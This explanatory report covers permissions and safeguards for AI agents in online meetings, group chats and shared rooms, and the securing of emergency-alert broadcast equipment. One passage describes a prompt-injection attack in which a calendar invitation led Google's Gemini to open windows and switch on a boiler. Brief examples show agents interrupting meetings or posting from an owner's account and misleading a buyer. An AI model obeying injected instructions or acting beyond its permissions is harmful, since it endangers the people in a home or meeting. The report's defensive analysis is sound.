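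Eight of the 15 interviewees reported what Ling and Stringhini call "some kind of PTSD", in themselves or other victims. These interviews can't establish a diagnosis, and people who volunteer to talk about an attack may have been more distressed than most victims. Only two said they had become reluctant to attend online meetings, but all 15 said they now took more precautions.

These accounts suggest that removing an agent should also cancel its credential for that meeting, since software can try to rejoin far more persistently than a person. University of Michigan's *Third-Party Apps/Bots Join Meetings Without an Invite* warns that a bot may try to return if the host's settings let removed participants rejoin. The host must also be able to mute or remove an agent without its owner's help. The owner may be looking at another window, and in a meeting of 180 people, identifying the owner could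 take several minutes.

One victim wanted an emergency button that any participant could press to stop the meeting, but intruders could press it too. A safer version would let any participant mute an agent until the host decides whether it may speak again. Muting a note-taker by mistake does no harm, but muting an agent that speaks for a disabled person would silence that person, so those agents need an exception.

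### Five permissions inside a meeting

The harm in these meetings came from what intruders could do after they joined. They used sound in 13 of the 14 meetings, posted abuse in the chat in five, and took over the screen in three. An agent's access should therefore consist of at least five permissions, each recorded in its own grant.

Joining should let an agent appear in the list of participants and do nothing else. Listening gives it access to what everyone says, including people who have never heard of the company that will store their words. Speaking interrupts whoever is talking. Sharing a screen replaces what everyone is looking at and can accidentally show a private document. A message to everyone may stay in the meeting chat after the agent leaves.

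Some agents that speak in meetings also need permission to listen. An agent that answers when someone says its name has to listen for the name, and in practice may hear the whole meeting. An agent that only reads out a prepared report doesn't need that permission.

The meeting software has to enforce these permissions, not just set defaults that participants can change. In one of the 14 meetings, the host had set a password, and everyone entered muted with their cameras off. Intruders still made obscene noises, presumably because participants could unmute themselves. They also posted abuse in the chat, which was open to everyone.

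A label helps only if people can see it where the agent acts. Ling and Stringhini point out that Zoom marked the real host in the list of participants but not in the video and chat panels, where the impersonation took place. An agent's label should appear on its video tile and beside every message it writes. It should also name the agent's owner, because people who see only "AI assistant" don't know whom to complain to.

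### How Zoom, Teams and Meet treat meeting bots

In 2026, the three large meeting services all changed how they treat outside bots. Zoom decided to require credentials from apps that join other organisations' meetings. Apps had been able to join these meetings anonymously, which made it hard for participants to understand why the apps were there, according to Zoom's *Requiring authorization for meetings joined outside of an app's account*.

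Since 2 March 2026, an app that joins such a meeting as someone's assistant has needed a credential from a user who has authorised it. Zoom's *Updates to Meeting SDK authorization* specifies that this user must already be in the meeting and that the app's session ends when the user leaves. Sirma's *Transitioning to On Behalf Of (OBF) tokens in Meeting SDK apps* describes the credential as short-lived, single-use and linked to that user in the participant list.

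This is close to the unique link in the 2020 study and adds a useful condition, since other people can turn to the owner if the agent misbehaves. But the owner may not be paying attention, and the credential doesn't limit what the agent says. The rule also doesn't cover every app. An app can join as the user instead of as the user's assistant, and other people may then see only a person's name. Apps joining meetings within their own Zoom account are exempt, so an organisation that builds its own agent has to set its own rules for it.

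Zoom apps can join a meeting as visible participants or receive its audio and video as a live stream without appearing in the meeting. Such a stream can continue after participants leave, provided the host has authorised the app. This gives the host control, but an app that only receives the stream has no video tile to label, so the meeting window itself should show that an agent is listening.

Microsoft Teams uses technical and behavioural signs to detect bots among outside participants. It labels a suspected bot and holds it in the lobby until an organiser, or in some meetings a presenter, admits it, even if the meeting lets everyone else straight in. Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization* says that the software misses some bots and sometimes labels people as bots. A host can correct a mistaken label by marking the participant "This is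 not a bot".

Detection of external bots is on by default in Microsoft Teams meetings. Microsoft said in *Identify external bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026) that the worldwide release would be complete by the end of October, and that organisers would also be able to remove a detected bot during the meeting. Administrators can also block detected bots automatically, using an option described in Microsoft's *Admin policy to automatically block identified external meeting bots from joining meetings* (2026). That option is off by default, and Microsoft expected to finish releasing it by the end of November. Bots registered inside the host's own organisation are unaffected, as Topedia's *Meeting Bot Detection in Microsoft Teams* (2026) explains.

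Since March 2026, Google Meet has shown hosts two queues of requests to join. One is for requests that need a closer look, and Meet suggests refusing these. Google Workspace's *Safeguarded guest admit flow in Google Meet* (2026) doesn't mention bots, but McCann (2026), in *Google Meet Launches Update to Better Screen Suspicious Bots*, reported that the suspicious queue could include them, while colleagues and invited guests go into the other. Glyphic's *Google Meet “Potential Risk” FAQ*, written for customers of a note-taking bot, warns that Meet may flag any outside bot.

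In May 2026 Google also announced an option that requires participants to agree before Meet starts automatic notes, a recording or a transcript. It paused the release on 17 June to improve the feature, according to Google Workspace's *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026). The option applies to Meet's own tools, so an outside agent that has already joined would need a separate rule.

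Zoom's credentials give the host better information than detection does, because they identify the person responsible, while detection only estimates whether a participant is software. Detection is still useful for finding undeclared bots. But most of these changes concern joining and recording, and an agent admitted from the lobby may still be able to speak whenever a human guest could.

### Agents in group chats

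People join a group chat at different times, and an agent that joins can stay for months. In many chats, every member can also read everything and post to everyone, permissions that a meeting host would want to keep separate.

Filters that block strangers help only a little. Google Workspace has announced a Google Chat setting that blocks messages from unknown senders. It could protect people from uninvited messages from outside agents, but an agent that a group member has added may not count as an unknown sender.

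The agent should have its own account in the chat. Muse wrote to the keyboard buyer from its owner's account. In a group, this could mislead hundreds of people at once, and nobody could mute the agent without also muting its owner.

Reading and posting should be separate permissions. The narrowest useful permission lets an agent see only the messages that address it and reply beneath them. Posting new messages to the whole group, messaging members privately and using mentions that notify everyone are broader permissions. An agent that answers unprompted, like the one OpenAI's product team uses in Slack, may suit colleagues in a channel made for questions, but members of a social group would probably find it intrusive.

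Whoever runs a group chat needs the same powers as a meeting host, including the ability to delete an agent's posts. Removing the agent stops it from posting again, but doesn't erase what it has already read and stored.

### Open meetings and assistive agents

Strict admission makes meetings harder to join, as victims of zoombombing recognized. The host of the 180-person hobby group had avoided registration because people would have to deal with it beforehand, and even a speaker had needed ten minutes to get in. He also didn't use a waiting room, because his older members often dropped out and rejoined. After the attacks, five of the 15 interviewees said hosts should keep security in mind even if joining became harder. Three thought the platforms should be responsible for security.

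Requiring registration does not guarantee that intruders stay out. They disrupted the one meeting in the study that required it, and returned after the host restarted the meeting.

People who rely on assistive software have a stronger complaint, because measures against unwanted bots can block their tools too. The University of Michigan reminds hosts that some bots serve users with accessibility needs, and advises asking the owner when a bot's purpose is unclear. But it also recommends requiring sign-in for meetings mostly among its own members, which blocks every outside bot, including assistive ones. VCU, a university in Virginia, has admitted only authorised apps since 12 March 2026, because its list of unwanted apps was growing too fast to block each one. An allowlist is easy to enforce, but a guest who depends on an unlisted captioning tool has to get it approved before the meeting or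 do without.

Bot detection brings a similar risk. Teams sometimes flags a human guest as a suspected bot and holds them in the lobby. People who join through unusual assistive software might be flagged more often, though Microsoft has published nothing on this. A flagged guest then depends on the host to let them in, and the host may have been told to admit no bots.

The objection is convincing against strict rules for joining, but much less so against strict rules for speaking. An open meeting can admit anyone and still keep newcomers muted until the host calls on them. A captioning agent needs to listen but never to speak. An agent that voices what its user types should have the same right to speak as the user, because the words are the user's. The host only needs to know what the agent does, and shouldn't ask the user about a diagnosis.

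Open admission still leaves some risk. A muted stranger can display an offensive picture, as intruders did in two of the 14 meetings, and somebody could pass off an ordinary talking bot as a speech aid. The host can remove either one once the problem appears. For a members' meeting, letting people in seems worth that risk.

### The centre's online meeting and its chat

The community centre holds an online meeting each term about the next timetable, and about 40 members usually come. The manager posts one link in the members' chat and requires no registration, because several members would struggle with it. Everyone enters muted, only the host can unmute people, and the meeting's chat is closed until questions begin.

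She adapts her rule for agents from UNC Charlotte's *How do I prevent AI bots such as Otter.ai and Read.ai*, which says an attendee needs the host's approval before bringing a bot. Users of assistive agents don't need approval and can just tell her when they arrive. Every agent joins under its own credential and is labeled with its owner's name.

| Permission | The centre's assistant | A member's note-taker | A member's speech aid |
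|---|---|---|---|
| Join | Yes | With its owner, if the host has agreed | With its user |
| Listen | During questions | If nobody objects | As far as its user needs |
| Speak | When the host calls on it | Never | Whenever its user may speak |
| Share a screen | The timetable, if the host agrees | Never | Same as its user |
| Message everyone | If the host agrees | Never | Same as its user |

Her meeting software has no separate setting for each row, so she must enforce some of them by hand. She asks the deputy to act as second host and watch the participants while she talks. When Anna's note-taker starts reading its summary aloud while the treasurer is speaking, the deputy mutes it and then removes it. Anna stays in the meeting and takes her own notes.

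In the 400-member chat, the assistant posts from an account called "Community centre assistant", which only the manager and her deputy can suspend. It sees only messages that mention it. It may post only about class changes, so it forwards other questions to the office.

A member then asks to add an agent that would read the whole chat and send him a summary each evening. The manager refuses, because 400 people have written there without expecting an outside company to process their messages. When she asks what he wants from the summaries, he says he keeps missing class changes. She has the assistant post a list of them every Sunday, which its grant already allows.

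## Speakers in homes and other shared rooms

Everyone within earshot of a loudspeaker hears what it plays, including the cleaner and the child waiting for a parent. The software controlling it may not detect that anyone is there, and the room has no participant list like the one a host sees in an online meeting, where each participant can also turn the sound down. A phone or smart speaker that listens for spoken commands can also pick up an announcement meant for people and act on it.

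Most of the research on these problems comes from homes, where people have used voice assistants for about ten years. A home is smaller than a community centre, and its owner knows nearly everyone in it, but in both places one person installs a device that others have to live with. In a home, those others include a partner, children, guests and paid workers.

### Who may use what in a household

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 425 adults in the United States about whom they would let do what in a connected home. Participants were recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant considered one of 22 device capabilities, such as playing music or deleting a door lock's records, and chose "always", "sometimes" or "never" for each of six people: a spouse,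 a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour.

Participants' answers differed sharply between capabilities of the same device. For a voice assistant, an average of 32.5% across the six relationships would never let the other person play music, while 59.7% would never let them order goods. The relationship mattered at least as much. Across all capabilities, an average of 93.5% would always give a spouse access, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter and 0.7% for a neighbour.

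A closer relationship did not always bring wider access, though. For live video from a camera, 57.1% would never give access to a visiting relative, compared with 33.3% for a babysitter, who might need it to look after a child. A person's task in the home can matter more than how well the owner knows them, which is a good reason for a grant to record a purpose.

Many answers also depended on context. Time of day mattered to 68.4% of the people who considered music, because they did not want it to disturb anyone's rest. On average, 43.6% said their decision could depend on who else was nearby. Some would allow more while they were there to supervise, but others saw no need for anyone else to have access when the owner was around to ask.

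These percentages are less precise than they look. The 425 participants were spread over 22 capabilities, so only about 19 people judged each one, and the 68.4% for music is probably 13 people. They were also judging imagined situations, and none of the capabilities was making an announcement, though playing music comes closest. More importantly, the participants answered as owners deciding who may control a device, and they were not asked what they would tolerate as listeners.

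The products of the time offered little such detail in their permissions. A Nest thermostat gave a second user either full control or none. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, pointed out that a smart home affects the physical surroundings of everyone who lives there, yet some smart home technology lacked even basic access control.

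### People who did not install the speaker

*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) describes how researchers sort bystanders in smart homes into three groups by their relationship to the owner. Visiting bystanders include friends, live-in bystanders include tenants and relatives, and uninvolved bystanders include neighbours and passers-by. All three groups can hear a loudspeaker. A visitor may hear only one odd announcement, while a tenant may hear announcements every day for a year. A neighbour may also hear them through a thin wall without ever having seen the device.

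*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) draws on earlier research showing that domestic workers often face surveillance technology they have no authority over. A nanny could unplug a speaker that keeps giving her reminders, but she might reasonably decide not to risk her employer's objection.

*Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025) reports that smart-speaker users in Saudi homes protected their privacy by unplugging the device, muting it or avoiding it. Those options suit people who own the device or live with its owner. It would be rude for a dinner guest to unplug the host's speaker, even if the speaker was intrusive.

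Nearly all this work concerns what devices record. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), for example, examines how the privacy policies of 20 video doorbells and smart cameras treat neighbours and visitors. There is much less research on people whom a device talks to without their agreement, but people who have no say over a device's microphone probably have no say over its loudspeaker either.

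Children are a special case because they can be both users and bystanders. The participants in the 2018 study would rarely let an 8-year-old use anything unsupervised, although fewer than half ruled out music. In June 2026 Google opened its Gemini home assistant to the whole family, including children, according to Android Authority's *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (2026). Parents may have become more relaxed since 2018, but families that still want to limit children's unsupervised use now have to set that limit themselves.

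### Assistants that choose when to speak

Older smart speakers mostly waited for a command. *SMH-Bench* (2026) describes how assistants built on language models have moved from parsing commands to making decisions based on what is happening in the household. These assistants can be more helpful and can also speak unprompted.

Earlier studies summarised in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) found that whether people welcome a speaker talking unprompted depends on the timing, how useful the message is, what they are doing and who is with them. People also differ in how much initiative they like. In a room with several people, the owner's preference applies to everyone unless a rule prevents it.

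*Jarvis* (2026) presents a speech agent for groups that tries to speak at the right time. The agent holds a prepared remark until there has been a long silence, nobody is speaking and the sound level has stayed low for a minimum time. It can also signal that it has something to say, then speak if someone says "go ahead" or stay quiet if someone says "not yet". If people interrupt after it has said enough, it drops the rest.

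These are good manners for a conversation. But a room can also be silent for a long time because people are taking an exam, observing a minute's silence for someone who has died, or letting a baby sleep. Silence can help an agent decide when to speak in a meeting where people have agreed to hear from it, but it doesn't show that the people in a room would welcome an announcement.

An assistant in a shared room can also say the wrong thing. In the virtual 3D rooms of *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), models relied heavily on which way a person was facing while speaking, even when that person was talking to someone else. Access to profiles of several people helped the models refer to the right person, but it also made them use more facts that nobody had mentioned in the shared conversation. In a private chat, such a fact reaches one person, but a smart speaker in a kitchen might tell the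 whole family about a job interview. An agent should therefore have permission to say aloud only what everyone in the room may know.

Distinguishing commands from other speech is harder still. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 scenes in a home with a smart speaker, cameras and a television. In 14 of them, a device should have done nothing because, for example, the apparent command came from the television or from one person talking to another. The other three scenes were two genuine commands and a real fall.

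The researchers estimate that simple detectors, such as one that reacts to a wake word, would have acted in all 17 scenes. The AI models tended instead to do nothing when they should have acted. Most of the nine versions tested acted wrongly in no more than one of the 14 scenes, but every version missed the fall, and only one carried out either of the commands. One model did worse when given a written transcript of the sound, acting wrongly in four of the 14 scenes.

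Seventeen scenes are too few to give reliable rates, and the models were small by 2026 standards, so stronger ones may do better. The test still shows how a single accuracy figure can mislead, because a system that refused everything would have been useless but right in 14 of the 17 scenes.

Google says its assistant now ignores background speech better and activates by accident less often, though Android Authority reports no error rates. According to Google's release notes, Gemini can also use context to judge when to ignore irrelevant speech. This is useful for someone setting a kitchen timer, but it would be weak protection for a door lock or a hall full of people.

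Assistants can also get genuine commands wrong. HomeBench, a test of language models in smart homes, includes requests that mix valid and invalid instructions for several devices. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) reports that the best model in the original tests got 38% of these right, though newer models have probably improved on that. Home Assistant, a popular open-source system, has a narrow interface that lets a model reach only the devices exposed to it. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez did not use it for their own agents because they wanted the agents to handle administrative tasks as well. An owner who only wants announcements can keep the narrow interface.

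### Devices that acted for the wrong people

In April 2017, a Burger King advertisement ended with an actor asking Google's home speakers about a hamburger, and speakers in viewers' homes answered by reading aloud from Wikipedia. The speakers had no safeguard to check that a command came from a person in the room. Kell (2017), in *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, reported on the advertisement the day it launched.

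Google quickly blocked the advertisement, but slightly different versions set off the speakers again the same evening, according to Fortune (2017), so blocking one recording is evidently not enough. The speakers also read out text that strangers could edit, some of whom had listed a "medium-sized child" among the possible ingredients. An agent that reads text from the web aloud to a room needs limits on which sources it may use as well as on who may ask.

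Home cameras caused much greater distress. In January 2019, the Nest security camera above a family's television in Orinda, California, played an alarm tone and a detailed false warning that North Korean missiles were heading for three American cities. Laura Lyons, the mother, told a local newspaper that it caused "five minutes of sheer terror" and another half hour working out what had happened. Her 8-year-old son crawled under a rug. Lyons had not known that the cameras had speakers, according to Government Technology's *Missile Hoax Hack Shows Gaps in Connected Security Cameras*.

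CBS News' *Hacked Nest Camera Terrifies Family With Warning Of North Korean Missile Attack* reports that Google, which owns Nest, said someone had stolen the family's password and nobody had breached Nest itself. The article adds that, according to Google, customers in nearly all the recent cases had not been using two-factor verification, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Lyons thought the company should have warned customers about earlier incidents. Nest emailed customers about two weeks later, and the headline of Pullen (2019), cited in *Why Are Security Cameras Getting Hacked?*, summarizes Nest's explanation as sloppy password management.

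Customers could have protected their accounts better, but the company shares the responsibility. A company that sells a camera with a loudspeaker can require a second proof of identity at login and leave the loudspeaker off until someone wants to use it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took a similar view of Ring, Amazon's camera company, in 2023. It alleged that Ring had suffered several password attacks in 2017 and 2018 but did not introduce common protections such as multifactor authentication until 2019.

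According to the FTC's complaint against Ring, intruders accessed the accounts, stored videos or live streams of about 55,000 US customers. The intruders spoke to some customers through the cameras, taunting children with racist slurs and threatening a family with violence. The proposed order required Ring to pay $5.8 million and to protect customer accounts with multifactor authentication. The FTC later sent customers more than $5.6 million in refunds.

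Prompt injection is another route, and it doesn't require access to anyone's account. Using only their own accounts, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that content in a calendar invitation could lead Google's Gemini assistant to open the windows, switch on the boiler and control the lights in an apartment. The missing safeguard was a separation between text the assistant reads and instructions it may carry out.

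The researchers told Google about the techniques in February 2025 and agreed to give it 90 days to respond. Google said in June that it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and software to detect injected instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risk from the windows as critical and the risk from the boiler and lights as high. They estimated that a combination of safeguards would lower the first to medium and the second to low. These lower ratings are closer to a forecast than a test result, because they come from scoring how difficult an attack would become. Google described its layers of protection in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), and wrote in a later post that such attacks are not the kind of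 problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

### Room, hour and loudness

Nothing stopped these failures because each device treated an outside signal as its owner's wish. Limits on the loudspeaker reduce the harm when this happens again.

Permission to use a speaker should name the rooms it covers, with no "everywhere" setting unless the owner adds one. *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements* describes a similar correction Google made for ordinary commands, after which "turn off the lights" should affect only the current room. Announcements should be limited in the same way, because sound in the wrong bedroom can wake someone who had nothing to do with the request.

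The hours when a speaker may talk should also differ by room. A kitchen speaker might talk until ten at night, while one in a nursery might never speak unprompted. The participants who wanted to limit music to the early evening were thinking about other people's rest, and speech probably disturbs rest at least as much as music does.

A volume limit works best when a person sets it by hand on the amplifier. If the agent can raise the limit, it could do so by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. People who are hard of hearing may miss messages played at a low volume, so important messages also need to appear in writing, such as on a screen by the door.

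The gate should also hold any announcement to a room that is empty or whose occupants are unknown. The announcement may set off another device in an empty room, where it helps nobody, or interrupt an event such as a funeral if the agent doesn't know who is there. The exception is a message that could prevent injury, but a building should have a proper alarm system for such messages that doesn't depend on an AI agent. Intruders can also hijack public-address systems, which is another reason to keep the alarm system separate from the agent.

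### A mute switch that software cannot override

A person in the room needs a way to stop the sound without an account, an app or the owner's help. The simplest way is a switch that cuts power to the loudspeaker. On many smart speakers, the mute button turns off only the microphone and the device can keep talking, so a complete design has separate switches for the microphone and the loudspeaker.

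Software should be able to read the position of a speaker's mute switch but not change it. If the agent can see that someone has muted the speaker, it can tell the owner that the message didn't get through. If it could also unmute the speaker, whoever controlled the agent would control the switch.

Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button as a last resort before some actions, but they did not count it as protection in their ratings because it relies on the user to notice. In a room, a soft chime and a pause of a few seconds would serve the same purpose, since people there could reach the switch before the agent speaks.

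Anyone could also switch the speaker off out of mischief, or forget to turn it back on. Missing an ordinary announcement is a minor problem, but missing a fire alarm would be unacceptable, so fire alarms must have their own sounders. Assistive devices need the same exception here as in meetings.

### Speech is not proof of a person

An agent should never treat speech from a device, including its own speaker, as a command or a confirmation, because a "yes" from a loudspeaker can be as clear as one from a person. The agent can ignore its microphone while it is talking, but it can't do that for a television next door, and the results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that models don't yet reliably distinguish speech from devices from speech from people.

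The safer approach is to limit what spoken commands can do. Anyone in the room may ask the time or stop the music, since a false command does little harm. Opening a door, buying something or making an announcement in another room requires a request from a logged-in user or a button press on a device the owner trusts. Answering a confirmation prompt requires the same.

*Jarvis* describes a polite agent that signals when it wants to speak. While it is signalling, it accepts a bare "go ahead" as permission, because speech recognition often drops the word "agent". In a conversation, the worst result is an unwanted remark. But if the same two words could release an announcement to a whole building, a line in a radio play could trigger that announcement.

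Speaker recognition doesn't remove the problem. According to He and colleagues, Google's assistant used it in 2018 to personalise reminders, not for security. They also warned of background noise and replayed recordings. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents with a list of authorised people and 216 scenarios, some of which include false claims of authority or pressure to hurry. The agent is instructed to check a person's identity and role first, but in a room it may have only a voice to check.

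A strict rule on speech disadvantages people who can't easily use a screen or a button and may need to make calls or open doors by voice. An owner can allow these voice commands for a named person on a device that person carries, which is a much narrower permission than accepting any voice in the room.

### Speaking from somewhere else

Someone talking through a speaker from elsewhere can't easily tell whom they are interrupting, and the people in the room can't see who is talking. Many participants in the 2018 study did not want anyone outside the house, except the owner or the owner's spouse, to control devices such as lights. From such answers, He and colleagues derived a default that lets visitors use devices only while they are in the house.

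Remote speech should require a separate permission that stays off until the owner turns it on, and a second proof of identity at login. The speaker should name the caller before playing the message. This would have helped the Lyons family little if an intruder was using their own account, but it helps with the more common problem of a relative who speaks through the device without warning.

A complete ban would go too far. A neighbour may need to answer the door while the owners are on holiday, a case that participants in the study raised themselves. A daughter may want to speak to her father through a device he finds easier than a phone, though he should be able to refuse the call or switch off the speaker.

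### Knowing whether anyone is there

The rule about unknown rooms gives owners a reason to install sensors, which monitor the people the rule is meant to protect. A camera could detect that the hall is full of mourners and send that information to the gate, but it could also record when the cleaner arrived, how long she sat down and whom she talked to.

A paper by He and colleagues discusses cameras, voices and wearable devices as ways of identifying people at home, and notes that cameras can track household activity in great detail. Processing the images locally could reduce that privacy risk, but the larger vision model that Zhang and colleagues tested needed about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, too much to run all day in a home. An owner who wants that quality of judgement would probably have to send the images to a cloud service.

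People seem to care where the processing happens. In the user study in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025), participants had more confidence in the privacy of a system that does much of its work at home than in that of cloud services. Their confidence reflects how private the system felt to them, though, and a live-in nanny might have answered differently from the person who bought it.

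Before allowing an announcement, the gate should check whether the room is in use and whether the activity there can be interrupted. This rarely requires knowing who is in the room. A timetable provides much of the information without any sensor. The gate can also use a simple motion detector, provided it keeps no history, but the detector will miss people sitting an exam. A member of staff who looks through the door gets better information than either provides. Identifying people by face or voice to decide whether to announce a room change would be disproportionate.

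### The centre's hall speakers

The community centre's manager has already set the hall speakers to "ask". She now adds rules for the room itself.

| Setting | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Room | Main hall only | The wiring: the corridor and changing rooms have a separate amplifier |
| Hours | Opening hours, never during exams, performances or private hire | The gate, using the hall timetable |
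| Loudness | Clear at the back of the hall, no louder | A limiter that she sets by hand |
| Occupancy | A member of staff has looked in during the past ten minutes | The gate, which asks for the time of the visit |
| Warning | A chime and a five-second pause | The gate |
| Mute | Anyone may use the switch by the hall door | The switch, which cuts the amplifier's power |
| Spoken commands | None | The hall has no microphone connected to the assistant |
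| Remote use | No approvals from outside the building | The gate accepts approvals only from the office computer |

She decides against a camera. The ten-minute rule is a nuisance, and staff could enter a time without having looked, but she trusts them more than a motion detector, which might miss thirty people sitting still. The fire alarm has its own sounders, so the mute switch doesn't affect it.

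The kitchen next to the hall has a smart speaker that volunteers use for timers. It picks up sound from the hall through the serving hatch, so she turns off its shopping and messaging and leaves the timers and radio on.

A week later, a burst pipe closes the small studio, and the yoga class has to move upstairs. The deputy looks into the hall, where the class is waiting, then goes to the office and approves the announcement. After the chime, the speaker gets as far as "Today's yoga class has moved to" before a father with a frightened toddler presses the switch. The assistant reads the switch's position, reports that the message stopped before the room number, and does not try again. The deputy walks back to the hall and tells the class herself.

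## Securing broadcast and emergency-alert equipment

The mute switch in the centre's hall works because only the loudspeaker comes after it. A device in that position is also a risk, because anyone who can feed sound straight into the amplifier can play it to the whole hall without passing it through the output gate.

Radio and television stations have had this weakness for decades, and in the United States they also carry emergency alerts. In June 2026, after intruders hijacked several radio stations, the FCC made cybersecurity standards mandatory for the Emergency Alert System (EAS) for the first time (Coats, 2026, *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio*).

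### From an official to a radio or a phone

An alert begins with an authority allowed to send one, such as a county emergency office. An official writes the message, marks the area and chooses how to send it.

The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), the order that contains the new standards, describes two ways alerts reach broadcasters. In the newer one, a device at each station collects the alert over the internet from IPAWS, the federal gateway. In the older one, stations monitor each other's broadcasts. A station sends an alert with coded tones that give the type of emergency, the area and the alert's expiry time. Devices at other stations decode the tones and repeat the alert if the area matches a list their own staff have entered. The alert moves along this "daisy chain" until every station serving the area has carried it.

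Mobile operators receive alerts from IPAWS and broadcast them to phones in the target area. They must cover the whole area and may overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, with exceptions for older networks and for phones with location services switched off.

NCTA, the cable industry's association, wanted the FCC to phase out the daisy chain, which dates from the Cold War. The FCC kept it because it still works when the internet and mobile networks fail. But a false alert at one station can spread to others listening to it.

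At the station, the alert device inserts the alert into the programme, and a studio-transmitter link carries the programme to a transmitter that may be miles away and unattended. IPAWS may have verified the sender, and the alert device may have checked the message, but both checks happen before the programme reaches the link. The transmitter broadcasts whatever it receives, so if an intruder replaces the audio on the link, listeners hear the replacement.

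### Four intrusions

| Incident | Missing safeguard | What people saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chicago television stations, November 1987 | A check on who was feeding the transmitter | A masked man in place of the programme |
| Television stations in Montana and elsewhere, February 2013 | New passwords to replace the factory ones | A false alert that the dead were rising and attacking people |
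| Four airports in Canada and Pennsylvania, October 2025 | Control over who could reach the loudspeakers | Political messages, some praising Hamas |
| Radio stations in Houston and Richmond, November 2025 | Properly secured equipment near the transmitter | Alert tones and a racist song |

In Chicago, engineers at the first station cut the intruder off within half a minute. The second station had nobody at its transmitter, and the intrusion there lasted about a minute and a half. The authorities never identified the man in the mask.

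The 2013 zombie alerts sounded more official because they came through the stations' own alert devices. Later, cable subscribers in Jefferson County, Washington, received a false warning of a "radiological hazard". This hoax was more dangerous than the zombie alerts because people might believe it and act on it.

Both radio stations were relying on backup equipment. Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* reports that a power cut had damaged the Houston station's tower equipment the day before intruders interrupted a live football game. According to the blog Media Confidential (2025), the station was using its backup transmitter site. At the Richmond station, a backup audio source had started automatically when the system detected silence. Staff may not log in to backup equipment for years, so an old password or a missing update can easily go unnoticed.

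Backups are still worth having. At Victoria airport, the intruders came in through an outside supplier's software, and staff regained control of the loudspeakers by switching to an internal system. A backup helps if it is as well protected as the main system and doesn't depend on the part that failed.

The FCC warned broadcasters after the Houston and Richmond attacks, but sources disagree on the date. The FCC's 2026 order gives Sunday 23 November 2025, the day of the Houston intrusion. *FCC urges radio stations to lock down Barix equipment after hacks* (Keys, 2025) gives Tuesday the 25th, and MeriTalk's *FCC Urges Action After Obscene Material Airs in Hack* gives Wednesday the 26th. Wednesday is the most likely date, since the warning cites the Houston attack and the FCC is unlikely to have written and released it the same day.

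### Three duties for every station

Before the 2025 warning, the FCC had emailed broadcasters about security in April 2020 and later issued a notice urging them to install updates, change factory passwords and check their logs for intruders (FCC, 2022). Successful attacks continued into 2026, and the FCC concluded that voluntary advice had failed.

The new rule took effect on 29 September 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). It applies to radio and television stations, cable systems and the other companies that carry EAS alerts, and gives them three duties.

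- Passwords. Stations must replace factory passwords before they broadcast. A new password needs at least 15 characters, with no dictionary words, and the station may not use it anywhere else. If staff suspect that someone has learned it, they must change it. A station can use another reasonably secure login method instead, such as one-time codes.
- Updates. Stations must promptly test and install the manufacturer's security updates. In a nationwide test in 2023, about 23% of alert devices had outdated software or no longer received regular updates.
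- Remote access. A firewall or a separate network must limit remote management to authorised people and devices. REC Networks, which advises small stations, had found 730 servers that showed an alert device's login page to anyone on the internet.

The duties cover the alert device, the studio-transmitter link and any remotely managed equipment that routes, processes or inserts content. NCTA wanted to limit the duties to the alert device. The FCC refused because an intruder who controls an unprotected link has a similar opportunity to send a false alert or block a real one. This is the most useful decision in the order for anyone designing an output gate.

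Exactly which equipment the rules cover has been less clear. SBE Chapter 36's *FCC Adopts New EAS Cybersecurity Rules*, written for broadcast engineers, included every internet-connected device in the signal chain, from automation systems to transmitters. In September, the FCC's answers to common questions narrowed the range of equipment under the password rule, as Hormell (2026) reported in *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes*.

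*Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups* (Langan, 2026) reports that a nationwide test of the Emergency Alert System on 17 November 2026 went smoothly. The test checked whether real alerts get through, so it provides little evidence about whether stations can block false ones.

### Why the FCC dropped its broader plan

In 2022 the FCC had proposed much more extensive rules, which would have required broadcasters and mobile operators to write a cybersecurity plan, carry it out and certify it every year. Broadcasters would also have had to report intrusions into their alert equipment.

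Broadcasters objected mainly to the time and money the framework would require. The FCC had assumed that each broadcaster would need ten hours a year. National Public Radio (NPR) replied that this estimate was at least ten times too low, because a local manager would need many hours just to understand the framework. The National Television Association estimated that a first assessment would cost $10,000 and each annual review about $2,000. Others feared that the FCC would punish stations for being attacked.

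The FCC later conceded that its cost estimate covered writing a plan but not carrying it out. It also left intrusion reporting to another agency, which was already preparing rules on it.

Some broadcasters opposed any uniform rules. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) wanted the FCC to contact the stations with outdated equipment instead of burdening all 27,000 or so. Native Public Media said its member stations had neither the money nor the expertise to comply. The FCC answered that it couldn't inspect thousands of stations one by one, and that weak security makes small stations attractive targets. Most of these objections date from 2022 and 2023 and were about the larger plan. The NAB applauded the rules the FCC finally adopted, according to *FCC Adopts New Cybersecurity Requirements for Alerting Systems* (Winslow, 2026).

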